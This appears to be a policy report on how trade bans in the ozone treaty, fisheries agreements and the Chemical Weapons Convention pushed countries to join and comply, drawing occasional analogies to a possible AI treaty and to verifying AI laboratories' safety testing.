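Developing countries that joined the treaty faced only a ceiling on CFC consumption per person until a freeze in July 1999, and some increased their use in the meantime. The OECD reports consumption of CFCs and halons in tonnes, weighted by how much each chemical harms the ozone layer.

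| Country or bloc | 1986 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Community/Union | 343,000 | 39,700 | −88% |
| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 | −85% |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 | +15% |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193% |

Some of this growth would have happened anyway as people bought refrigerators. But the fund also gave countries a reason to build more capacity, since they could expect more money to close it later, and higher consumption in the 1990s raised the level at which their consumption would be frozen. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Executive Committee then stopped funding such projects, and it refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995. By 1999 China was making 90 per cent of the world's halons. DeSombre worried at the time that large producers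 would use their growing output to demand ever higher payments.

### Substitutes made joining cheaper

Good substitutes did not exist when governments signed the protocol. The American chemical company DuPont had stopped researching most potential substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, during the negotiations. In October of that year it announced that alternatives could be on sale within five years if the incentives were right. The protocol provided those incentives because customers around the world would have to buy substitutes. By 1988 DuPont and AT&T were announcing competitively priced replacements for several uses.

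Domestic taxes also helped. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. The United States introduced a tax of $1.37 a pound on the most common CFCs in 1990 and had raised it to $5.35 by 1995, which roughly tripled the price of many of them. American producers had already come to support an international treaty, because they expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them.

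Many firms found that they didn't need a replacement chemical. In 1989 DuPont predicted that methods using no fluorocarbons would replace CFCs in 32 per cent of the market by 2000, and in 1993 it raised the figure to 49 per cent. Electronics makers often found cheaper ways of cleaning. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

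The falling cost of compliance matters for judging the trade ban, because even a modest threat could outweigh a low cost, and some firms would have switched to substitutes with no threat at all. South Korea's electronics industry faced a high compliance cost in 1990 and a much lower one a few years later. Safety testing for AI might become cheaper in the same way, but if a treaty limited how capable models could be, developers would have no obvious substitute for the models it ruled out.

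### What ratification statistics can show

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, combined the dates on which countries ratified the protocol's amendments with a World Bank database of regional trade agreements. They identified 44 agreements with a clause on ozone-depleting chemicals or the protocol itself, 36 of them legally binding and open to dispute settlement. Countries with more exposure to trade agreements ratified the amendments faster. Agreements without ozone clauses also sped up ratification, but those with them had a greater effect. The paper suggests that governments did not want to risk their gains from freer trade.

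The study supports the general idea that countries can use trade to speed up ratification, but it can't show that Article 4 brought in the original holdouts. The earliest trade agreements with ozone clauses took effect in 1994, after South Korea, China and India had all joined the protocol. The clauses also carried a much larger potential penalty, because a country that breached them could lose access to markets for a broad range of goods, while Article 4 covers only the chemicals and products that contain them.

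Ulrich Wagner modelled ratification of the protocol as a game played over time. He used the date when each government ratified to estimate whether its decision hastened or delayed the others'. A trade ban should prompt governments to join once others have, but they might also have joined at about the same time because the fund had just opened or substitutes had become cheaper.

Article 4 threatened every non-party at the same time, so nobody can compare countries that faced the ban with similar ones that did not. For the holdouts that mattered most, the case histories are better evidence than the statistics, though there are only a few.

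### Smuggling in the 1990s

Near-universal membership did not stop cheating. Industrial countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996, except for exempt uses and supplies for developing countries, but millions of car air conditioners still ran on them. Converting one cost between $200 and $800. A garage that refilled air conditioners with smuggled CFCs could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year, and industry sources thought that up to a fifth of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market.

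The ban on trade with non-parties did not address CFC smuggling, because so much of the supply came from parties. Investigators suspected that much of it came from Russia, a party that had missed its phase-out deadline. Developing countries could still produce CFCs legally, and industrial countries could still make some for export to them. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal and hard to distinguish from new ones, or declared them as cargo in transit to another country and then sold them on arrival.

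In 1997 the parties agreed that every member must license its imports and exports of the chemicals, starting in 2000. They also barred any member still producing a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled stocks of it. But they rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with members that failed to set up a licensing system. They were more cautious about threatening each other than they had been about threatening non-members. Victor found that the same reluctance had appeared earlier, when countries that doubted their own ability to comply resisted a tougher procedure for handling breaches. The United States also lost enthusiasm for a tougher procedure, because it did not want a ruling that it had underpaid the fund.

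With Russia, the parties relied mainly on money. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, but the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, offered to pay for its phase-out if the Implementation Committee approved Russia's plan.

DeSombre judged that the black market would fade as old air conditioners wore out, and that the taxes and staggered deadlines behind it had done more good than harm. This is a reasonable defence of the treaty as a whole, but it offers little support for the trade controls.

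### The CFC-11 emissions

A more serious breach came to light two decades later. Developing countries were supposed to stop producing CFCs by 2010, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual worldwide emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. No country had reported any new production.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. They estimated that the region released about 7,000 more tonnes a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and most of the region's increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

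China had been a party since 1991, so it was not subject to Article 4's restrictions on trade with non-parties. The parties respond to a breach mainly by helping the country return to compliance, and as Lundberg and colleagues note, they reserve the loss of treaty rights and privileges for extreme cases. They did not impose that penalty on China. International attention and Chinese enforcement against illegal producers seem to have reduced emissions considerably without it. By 2019 worldwide emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes a year, close to their level before the rise.

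The episode still exposed a weakness in a system that relies on governments to report their own figures. The campaign group EIA (2025) notes that a series of official reviews after the CFC-11 discovery found gaps in the treaty's institutions, and it considers it legitimate to ask whether those institutions are fit for purpose. In 2023 and 2024, measurements of two other controlled gases, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, again raised suspicions of illegal emissions in China. Anyone can check for such emissions by sampling the atmosphere from outside a country's borders, but no equivalent measurement would reveal that an AI laboratory had skipped a safety test.

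### The Kigali Amendment

The protocol's newest trade ban, on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), has not yet begun. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to cut back HFCs, which had replaced the earlier chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The ban, set out in the current text of Article 4 published by UNEP, covers both imports of HFCs from non-parties and exports to them. The Kigali amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, but the trade ban starts on 1 January 2033, and only if at least 70 parties have ratified the amendment by then.

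More than 160 parties have now ratified, well above the threshold. China and India ratified in 2021 and the United States in 2022, all more than ten years before they could have lost any trade by staying out, so the ban is unlikely to have been their main reason. By then the parties had three decades of experience with the fund, developing countries again had later deadlines, and manufacturers of the next generation of refrigerants wanted a world market for them. The 2033 date may still have influenced companies planning factories that would run for decades, and any government that remains outside has several years' notice of the trade it could lose.

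## Fisheries: import bans, catch documents and vessels that change flag

On the high seas, a fishing vessel is subject mainly to the laws of its flag state, the country that registers it. An owner can therefore avoid a fishing agreement's catch limits by registering the vessel in a country outside the agreement, and still sell the fish in member countries. Regulators use the term "flag of convenience" for a registry that accepts foreign owners and does little to regulate them.

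The ozone negotiators worried that factories would move to non-parties, but a ship can change country far more easily. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found in the early 2000s that Belize, Malta and the Cook Islands could register a vessel in less than a day. The flag state collects a fee, but the owner, crew and catch may never enter the country. *Fishing under Flags of Convenience* (DeSombre, 2005) reports that fishing bodies first tried to persuade such states to join, with little success. They then turned to the countries that bought the fish.

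*Trade Measures to Combat IUU Fishing* (Hosch, 2016) cites an estimate of 11 to 26 million tonnes of illegal catch a year, at a time when the recorded marine catch was about 80 million tonnes. IUU stands for illegal, unreported and unregulated.

### Import bans on Atlantic tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its members. From September 1993, members had to refuse frozen bluefin tuna that arrived without a statistical document, and in June 1994 the rule expanded to fresh bluefin, according to FAO's *ICCAT Recommendations & Resolutions Relating to Compliance*. An official of the flag state had to validate each document. ICCAT wanted better trade figures, but gaps in the scheme made them disappointing. The documents did show which non-member countries' vessels were catching the fish, which Hosch calls an unintended consequence.

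In 1995 ICCAT formally identified Panama, Honduras and Belize as countries whose vessels were undermining its bluefin limits. It relied on catch and trade data and on sightings of vessels, including some from Belize and Honduras in the Mediterranean during the closed season, when bluefin spawn. A year later it adopted import bans, the first by any regional fisheries body. In its decision on Belize and Honduras, ICCAT (1996) noted that Belize had not replied to its requests and that Honduras had replied without acting. Panama had passed a resolution to control its vessels but was still exporting a lot of bluefin to Japan, and in a separate decision ICCAT (1996) gave it until 1 January 1998 to comply.

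| | Panama | Honduras | Belize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 |
| Bluefin ban took effect | 1 January 1998 | 4 August 1997 | 4 August 1997 |
| Further bans adopted | None | Swordfish 1999, bigeye tuna 2000 | Swordfish 1999, bigeye tuna 2000 |
| Joined ICCAT | 28 December 1998 | 30 January 2001 | 19 July 2005 |
| Decision to lift the bans | 1999 | 2001 (bluefin, swordfish), 2002 (bigeye) | 2002, effective 1 January 2004 |

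The accession dates come from Verdragenbank's *International Convention for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas*, part of the Dutch government's treaty database.

Each ban would end once ICCAT decided that the country's fishing complied with its rules, whether or not the country had joined. The bans on Belize ended eighteen months before it became a member, and in 2011 ICCAT lifted a later ban on Bolivia, which had not joined. The ozone treaty's compliance exemption was similar, but ICCAT banned only countries that it had first identified and warned.

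Most members could enforce these bans at almost no cost. The US fisheries agency, NMFS, expected no major economic effect from carrying out a later round of ICCAT decisions, because the United States had imported little or none of the fish in question from the countries concerned (*Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Atlantic Trade Restrictive Measures*, 2004). Japan bought most of the bluefin, but its own large tuna fleet competed with the vessels outside the regime.

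All three governments acted against ships on their own registers. Panama stopped registering bluefin vessels in November 1997 and cut its register to 85 licensed fishing vessels. ICCAT (1999) lifted the ban on Panama while noting evidence that some Panamanian vessels might still be breaking the rules. By October 2000 Honduras had removed 228 of its 269 international fishing vessels from its register and suspended the other 41. Belize removed 668 ships in 2001 and revised its fisheries law, and ICCAT (2002) agreed to lift its bans on Belize on condition that the country completed these measures within a year.

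These countries gave up little by making the concessions. A country that offers a flag of convenience earns registration fees but receives little of the money from the fish, so Hosch assumes the bans themselves did these countries only minor economic harm. In the terms of the ten-country example, both the penalty and the cost of restraint were low. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a country would respond if it had to restrain an industry it values.

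### Where the vessels went

A ship struck off one country's register can keep fishing under another flag. Recorded tuna imports from Belize and Honduras had almost ceased by 2002. Imports from Bolivia fell by 99.7 per cent between 2002 and 2003, immediately after ICCAT banned imports of Bolivian bigeye tuna. Belize's exports gradually resumed after the bans against it ended, but Honduras's did not, probably because its vessels had registered elsewhere.

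ICCAT found evidence that many owners had changed flags to evade its trade measures. Belize told FAO that vessels were moving to other registries without requesting a deletion certificate, which put them beyond the reach of Belize's penalties. In 2002 and 2003 ICCAT had to adopt new import bans against Bolivia, Sierra Leone and Georgia.

Some of these changes of flag were an improvement. Many of the vessels were large longliners (ships that trail long lines of baited hooks) with Taiwanese owners. World imports of tuna from Taiwan rose by 21 per cent between 2002 and 2004, and Hosch suggests that part of the fleet had returned to Taiwan's register, where a government that cooperated with ICCAT could supervise it. The number of large tuna longliners under flags of convenience fell from 248 in 1999 to about 30 in 2003. The bans explain only part of this fall, because Japan and Taiwan were also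 shrinking their fleets and running costs were rising.

ICCAT then began to restrict individual vessels as well as countries. In 2002 it created a list of large vessels authorized to fish and a blacklist of vessels presumed to have fished illegally. The United States now refuses fish from large vessels that are not on the first list and from any vessel on the blacklist. Restricting vessels deals with reflagging better than banning imports from a country, because a ship can stay on the blacklist after it changes flag.

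The number of countries that join an agreement is a poor measure of its success. *Flags for Sale*, a statistical study of 38 factors that might attract foreign vessels to a flag, found that the attractive flags belong to countries that largely fail to cooperate on fisheries, regardless of which major agreements they have ratified.

### Overfishing by members

The bluefin catch stayed too high despite the bans on outsiders, because members were also exceeding the legal limit. Hosch reports that vessels from countries such as France and Italy under-reported their catches, with the unreported catch at roughly double the limit. ICCAT banned bluefin from one member, Equatorial Guinea, which had caught the fish despite having a quota of zero, but it imposed no such ban on the European members.

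The situation changed in 2008, when ICCAT introduced a stricter catch document. It certifies that a catch was legal when the vessel landed it, whereas the old statistical document recorded only where the fish came from when it entered trade. Japan, which bought an estimated 90 per cent or more of all bluefin, began to check the paperwork closely and turned away more than 3,500 tonnes in one year, about a sixth of its supply.

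Japan's imports of Atlantic bluefin fell by 89 per cent between 2007 and 2014, partly because Japanese consumers were eating less raw tuna. But ICCAT's scientists found that illegal catches of the eastern stock fell sharply after 2008, and the stock began to recover from about 2010. ICCAT had tightened other controls in the same years, so it is uncertain how much the catch document contributed.

Sales can also go unreported. According to the newspaper Dawn, the conservation group WWF found that traders had sold bluefin caught by several ICCAT members' fleets through intermediaries in Panama, perhaps without the fish ever reaching the country. Available records did not show that any of the shipments had been reported to ICCAT.

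### The toothfish document

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. In the mid-1990s, illegal catches of toothfish, a valuable deep-water fish that restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass, were several times larger than the licensed catch. CCAMLR's catch document scheme began in 2000.

The flag state issues a catch certificate for the fish that a vessel unloads. Port officials check the certificate, and it passes to the first buyer. Each time a trader exports or re-exports some of the fish, the exporting country issues a trade certificate that includes the catch certificate's number. Importing countries in the scheme refuse fish that arrives without these papers.

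Every certificate also goes into a central registry, which has accepted only electronic submissions since 2010. The registry can in principle reveal when a trader exports more fish under a certificate than the vessel landed. But exporters may list several catch certificates on one trade certificate, and once they have mixed batches this way, illegal fish become hard to spot further down the supply chain.

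A country can take part in the catch document scheme without joining CCAMLR by appointing an authority to issue and check the documents, as China did before it became a member. Members may sell certified fish to anyone. Taking part gives a country access to the better markets, where certified toothfish sells for 20 to 30 per cent more than uncertified fish. But the scheme had large gaps. In September 2014 CCAMLR counted 23 non-members that might have caught or traded toothfish over the previous five years without cooperating.

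The illegal share of the catch nevertheless fell from about 39 per cent in 2000/01 to around 6 per cent by 2014. The 2014 figure comes from an association of legal toothfish companies, which credits both the catch document and other enforcement. Naval patrols and arrests helped, as did the closing of ports in Mauritius and Namibia to illegal landings. Hosch thinks the document had less effect than ICCAT's because no single country dominated the toothfish market as Japan dominated the bluefin market. In 2015 the pirate vessel Kunlun landed its toothfish in Thailand as "grouper", a fish that needs no certificate.

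Illegal operators also changed flags. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues, 2010) compiled 147 records of suspected illegal activity by 72 vessels between 1995 and 2009. In the first five years, CCAMLR members Argentina and Chile together accounted for 40 per cent of the records with a known flag. In the last five, the non-members Togo and Equatorial Guinea accounted for 38 and 23 per cent respectively. Over the full 15 years, the flag states' average scores for effective government and control of corruption fell steadily.

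The total illegal catch was also falling, so reflagging did not cancel out the gains. But the remaining vessels had registered with governments that had little ability to control them. Trade pressure can make a government willing to police its register without giving it the means to do so.

### The EU's warning cards

ICCAT and CCAMLR agreed their measures among many countries, but the European Union acts alone, as the United States did with its shrimp and tuna rules, which exporting countries challenged under trade law. An EU regulation of 2008, in force since 2010, requires a certificate from the flag state for imported sea-caught fish. It also lets the EU penalise governments that fail to control their vessels. The European Commission first holds talks with the government, then may issue a formal warning (a yellow card). If the government still does too little, it gets a red card and the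 EU bans its fish. The Commission had given cards to 23 countries by mid-2016, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Analysis Highlights Common Failures in Fight Against Illegal Fishing* (2016).

Hosch found no sign that the certificates had affected trade. They were on paper, and there was no central registry to show when a trader had used one twice. The cards had more effect.

- South Korea received a yellow card in November 2013. The Commission withdrew it in April 2015, after the government had closed loopholes and rewritten the law on its distant-water fleet, the vessels that fish far from home.
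- Thailand had a yellow card from April 2015 to January 2019 and replaced its main fisheries law in that time. More than half of those interviewed for *Elucidating the Paradox of Regulating Environmental Sustainability (Mis)management and Motivations*, a study of Thai fisheries, expected the new rules to bring significant gains for conservation, though some found them hard to manage.
- Taiwan had one from October 2015 to June 2019 and passed a tougher law for its distant-water fleet. The EU did not have to decide whether Taiwan was a state, the question that had confused British officials under the ozone treaty.
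- Belize, Cambodia and Guinea received the first bans, in March 2014, and Sri Lanka's began in January 2015. The EU lifted the ban on Belize within a year and those on Sri Lanka and Guinea in 2016. Cambodia's stayed in place.

*Driving Improvements in Fisheries Governance Globally* (2022), by the environmental group Oceana, examines four carded countries. All four had begun large reforms within a year of their cards, according to a summary by IUU Watch, a coalition of campaign groups. The Solomon Islands, for example, doubled its number of fisheries officers. Oceana and IUU Watch both support the scheme, and new laws and extra staff are only a step towards less illegal fishing. In 2016 Hosch found no clear evidence that illegal fishing had declined.

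*Economic impacts of the European Union carding system on global fish trade* (Kim and Lim, 2024) estimates that a country's fish exports to the EU fall by an average of 23 per cent after a yellow card and 83 per cent after a red one, equivalent to tariffs of 5 and 43 per cent. A yellow card is a warning and bans nothing, so the 23 per cent fall suggests that buyers start looking elsewhere as soon as a ban becomes possible. This gives a government a reason to act early, but it also means that the warning itself penalises the country.

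*Effects of the EU's Carding System for IUU Fishing* (2022) covers 26 carded countries and also finds losses, especially after red cards. Countries with more corruption or larger wild catches were less likely to get their cards removed. The study does not account for sales to other large buyers such as Japan, the United States and China, so it cannot show how much of the fish was sold elsewhere.

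A red card can also hurt people who broke no rules, because it covers all of a country's sea-caught fish. The owner of an industrial vessel can escape it by changing flag, but a village fisherman cannot. American law allows penalties limited to the fleet and species involved, though by 2016 the United States had not imposed any under its identification process.

Reforms do not always last. ICCAT released Panama from its ban in 1999, but the EU has since given the country two yellow cards. The second was still in force in late 2025, and a European audit due in 2026 could lead to a ban, according to *Illegal Unreported Unregulated (IUU) Fishing* (2025) on the shipping blog raytodd.blog.

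### China and the limits of market pressure

The countries whose fish ICCAT and the EU banned were small economies, and several had little to lose by turning foreign vessels away. South Korea, Thailand and Taiwan were bigger, but they had valuable seafood exports to protect. Hosch expects a threat to work better on a country that sells a lot of seafood to whoever makes the threat. The best results came where one rich market bought most of the catch and had a record of where it came from. A freely downloaded AI model may have no such record. A small state where an AI company was merely registered would be in much the same position as Honduras, but China would not.

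China has the world's largest distant-water fleet but has never received an EU card. Critics see a double standard, since 48 per cent of the countries the EU had carded by 2016 were small island developing states. The regulation also lets the EU penalise a country for failing to control its vessels but not for letting illegal fish through its ports or factories. This gap helps China, which processes a great deal of fish that other countries catch. European companies buy much of that fish, so a ban would hurt them as well.

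In the Commission's defence, a card is supposed to depend on whether a government cooperates, and the Commission has pursued the issue with China through talks. It has also carded South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand, which were not easy targets. This defence is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it. Hosch complains that the EU's standards for issuing cards are unclear, whereas American officials publish detailed reasons in their reports to Congress. He counted 51 identifications on the EU and American lists, and only three countries appeared on both.

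The United States raised "concerns" about China as a flag state in its 2019 report to Congress. In *Unilateral Trade Measures and the Importance of Defining IUU Fishing*, Honniball treats this as a case study in the limits of American trade measures. Those limits depend largely on how American law defines illegal fishing.

China has joined the main fisheries bodies. It acceded to ICCAT in October 1996, the year of the first import bans, which targeted other countries. In June 1997 it declared that the convention would not apply to Hong Kong for the time being. Complaints about its fleet have continued since it joined. A document submitted to ICCAT in 2023 alleges shark finning and abuse of crew on vessels belonging to CNFC, a Chinese state-owned company. The allegations are based on crew testimony, with photographs and vessel tracking where available.

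In the Southern Ocean, China was using CCAMLR's catch documents while some illegal toothfish vessels flew its flag. Österblom and colleagues collected records for 2005 to 2009, and Chinese-flagged vessels made up 8 per cent of those with a known flag. All the Chinese records date from before China joined. It acceded to the convention in 2006 and became a full member of the commission in 2007. By the end of the study, none of the illegal vessels known to be active flew a member's flag. Membership also gave China a veto, because CCAMLR decides by consensus, and China and Russia have since blocked proposals for new marine protected areas. A country that joins a regime, under pressure or not, can slow it from inside.

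In 2025 China also joined the Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty in force since 2016 that requires countries to inspect foreign fishing vessels and turn away those suspected of illegal fishing. The government presented the move as part of its fight against illegal fishing and its role as a responsible fishing nation. No large importer had threatened to ban Chinese fish if China stayed out, so trade pressure probably doesn't explain the decision. The agreement also imposed fairly light obligations on China, since its main duties concern foreign vessels in Chinese ports and it doesn't limit the size or catch of China's own fleet.

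## Chemical weapons, hazardous waste and mercury: industry pressure and large holdouts

How much a trade ban sways a government depends a lot on whether the companies that would lose business complain. There is little evidence of what South Korean exporters told their officials about the ozone treaty. There is plenty of evidence of what American companies told theirs about the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, in letters, hearing transcripts and speeches on the Senate floor. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, requires members to destroy any they have, and restricts trade with countries that stay outside.

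### Three lists of chemicals

Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, and a single chemical step turns it into mustard gas. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar describe the trade rules for each schedule in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, written for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty.

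| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) |
| Peaceful use | Little or none | Some, in modest quantities | Often large-scale |
| Trade between parties | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes only, with 30 days' notice | Allowed, with yearly declarations | Allowed, with yearly declarations |
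| Trade with non-parties | Banned | Banned since 29 April 2000 | Exports need an end-use certificate |

The Schedule 2 ban prevents non-parties from buying these chemicals from members or selling to them. It began three years after the treaty took effect, and until then members could trade with non-parties with an end-use certificate. The ban exempts consumer goods packaged for retail sale and some products that contain only a small amount of a Schedule 2 chemical.

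Members can still export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties, but only with a certificate from the buyer's government. The government must state the type and quantity of the chemical, its end use, and the names and addresses of the end users. It must also promise that nobody will re-export the chemical or use it for a banned purpose.

Unlike the ozone treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt non-members that comply with its terms. A country that gave up chemical weapons under its own laws but did not join would still lose its Schedule 2 trade, and the United States was very nearly in that position in 1997.

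Even drums of chemicals are hard to track. Exporting and importing countries often declare different amounts for the same trade, because governments count mixtures differently, a shipment leaves in one year and arrives in the next, or a clerk confuses the units. The OPCW then writes to both governments and encourages them to review their figures.

The lists also go out of date. In a statement in the Congressional Record (1997), Senator Jon Kyl, who opposed the treaty, cited news reports that Russia could make two new nerve agents, A-232 and A-234, from ingredients the treaty did not cover. Members did not change the lists until 2019, when they added agents of this type to Schedule 1.

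### How the chemical industry lobbied the Senate

The United States had led the negotiations, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate, where Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to defeat it. But the convention's minimum-participation clause required only 65 ratifications, and Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996. The convention would therefore take effect on 29 April 1997 whatever the Senate did. If the United States was still outside three years later, American companies would lose their trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with members.

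Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, reminded his colleagues that the United States had itself insisted on the ban under Presidents Reagan and Bush. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, warned that American companies would suffer restrictions originally meant for rogue states.

Biden was speaking at a hearing on 15 April 1997, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The most important industry witness was Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which had just under 200 member companies. The industry exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year. In 1996 the CMA had warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in export sales if the United States stayed out of the convention.

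Helms pointed out that the CMA had since lowered its upper estimate of lost exports to $227 million. Webber corrected the record, saying that the $500 million to $600 million was the value of all the trade at risk, imports and exports together. RPC's *Important Questions Remain* (1997), which set out the case against the treaty alongside its supporters' replies, calculated that $227 million was about 0.38 per cent of American chemical exports. Up to $426 million of imports was also at risk, but the paper argued that American firms could make those chemicals themselves and might well gain overall.

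Helms then claimed that one pesticide, amiton, accounted for more than half of the exports in question, and that most of it went to countries that had not ratified. If he was right, much of the loss would not occur, because the ban would affect only trade with members. Webber said he did not have the numbers and agreed to supply an analysis. The committee had not received it when the transcript went to press.

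The original figure stayed in use even though it was wrong. Eight days after the hearing, a senator from Massachusetts told the Senate that rejecting the treaty would damage the industry's $60 billion export business, and cited the estimate of $600 million a year (Congressional Record, 1997).

### Why the industry cared, and what else moved votes

The industry had reasons to support the treaty beyond protecting 0.38 per cent of its exports. In 1996 the heads of 53 chemical companies warned that staying out could damage their standing as the world's preferred supplier, and supporters feared that customers would associate American firms with chemical weapons. The companies also already faced strict American export controls, and the treaty would hold their foreign competitors to a standard closer to their own. American producers of CFCs had supported the ozone treaty for much the same reason.

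The compliance burden was also light. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations, more than 90 per cent of them on a simple three-page form, and about 40 commercial sites a year to receive routine inspections. The industry had spent years helping to draft these rules and, by Webber's account, had supported the project for close to 20 years, so the trade ban strengthened a position the companies already held.

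Companies that disliked the treaty worried mostly about losing secrets. Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm, feared that visitors could copy its processes from details such as the operating temperature. Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described a mock inspection of a rocket propellant plant. Samples taken outside the building revealed which chemicals the plant used and much about how it used them, all of which was classified. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that officials would agree with each company beforehand on what inspectors could see. Bailey thought this would not help if samples from outside the building could reveal secrets. AI developers could raise the same objection to outside audits.

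Helms said the CMA did not speak for the thousands of smaller businesses the treaty would affect. But FAS's *Business backs the CWC* reports that the main small-business lobby, the National Federation of Independent Business, denied opposing the treaty and no longer expected it to affect the lobby's members. Other opponents questioned the industry's motives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* linked the CMA's support to the prospect of selling more chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber angrily rejected this suggestion in his testimony.

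Security arguments probably counted for more with undecided senators. Chuck Hagel, a Republican on the committee, said at the hearing that he would vote on the national interest and that commerce mattered much less to him. According to the Congressional Record, General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that he and the other chiefs fully supported early ratification. Bob Dole, the previous year's Republican presidential candidate, announced his support on 23 April. By then, senators had agreed on 28 conditions to reassure doubters. One required a criminal search warrant for inspections of suspected breaches if the site's owner did not consent, and another capped the American contribution to the OPCW at $25 million a year.

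The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it the next day, four days before the treaty took effect.

The United States was also easy to persuade because it had already decided to give up its chemical weapons. Congress had voted in 1985 to end production and start destroying the stockpile. Kyl and other opponents of the treaty supported that policy and expected it to continue with or without the treaty. Joining therefore required some paperwork and money and exposed trade secrets to some risk, but it didn't require the country to give up any weapons it planned to keep. The prospect of losing $227 million in exports probably would not have persuaded the Senate to give up an arsenal that the military still wanted.

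Other big countries followed quickly. Opponents had warned that the United States, Russia and China held 99 per cent of known chemical weapons and that none of them had ratified. China ratified on the same day as the United States, and Russia, Iran and Pakistan did so by the end of the year. The approaching trade ban may have helped, but so did the chance to shape the new organisation from the start and, for Russia, Western money. Kyl reported that Russia had refused to ratify without substantial Western aid for destroying its stockpile, and Western governments later paid for part of the work.

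### Four countries outside

The convention had 193 parties in August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Israel had signed in 1993 but never ratified. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed.

South Sudan is a poor country that became independent only in 2011. Its representatives attend OPCW meetings, and nothing suggests that it wants chemical weapons. Its absence from the convention probably has more to do with a weak administration than with any calculation about trade. The other three holdouts have security reasons for staying out.

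NTI's *Israel Chemical Overview* reports that Israel will not ratify until more of the region takes part. Egypt has long refused to join while Israel stays out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Syria used a similar argument before 2013. President Vladimir Putin of Russia said at the time that Syria held chemical weapons in response to Israel's military capabilities, according to The Forward's *Israel Won’t Ratify Chemical Arms Treaty Before Its Neighbors Do, Officials Say*. A ban on trading a few chemicals does nothing to settle this dispute, which is partly about nuclear weapons.

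Some Israelis have argued for ratifying anyway. Iran Watch's *Israeli Policy on the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out their case, including the hope that each new member in the region would put more pressure on Egypt, Syria and Libya. In an open letter, the president of the Israeli Chemical Society urged the prime minister to ratify, according to EuChemS's *Chemists Urge Israel to Ban Chemical Weapons* (2016). Libya and Syria have since joined, but Israel and Egypt have not.

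These countries never had much to lose from the trade ban. Industry uses Schedule 2 chemicals only in modest amounts, and the Schedule 3 chemicals it needs in bulk are still available with a certificate. Israel could lose some sales without serious harm to its economy. North Korea had even less to lose, because United Nations sanctions already forbid most of its trade. It has not formally answered the OPCW's attempts to contact it.

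Israel and Egypt are in some ways like the second bloc in the ten-country example, but they stay out because of fear rather than trade, and neither wants to disarm first. Here too, it would make sense to negotiate with them together. The Trench's *Engaging Israel on CWC Ratification* describes a meeting in Tel Aviv where campaigners promoted Israeli ratification together with talks on a Middle East free of non-conventional weapons.

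### Syria joins under threat of attack

Kyl complained in 1997 that the countries that worried him most, Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea, had not signed. Three of the four later joined, but the ban on Schedule 2 trade had little to do with it. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a settlement with the United States and Britain, in which it stood to gain relief from much wider economic sanctions. Iraq joined in 2009, six years after an American-led invasion overthrew its government.

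Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention because it feared an attack, after thirteen years of exclusion from Schedule 2 trade had failed to persuade it. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared to bomb it. Russia, Syria's ally, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria submitted its accession on 14 September. By June 2014 it had shipped out the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

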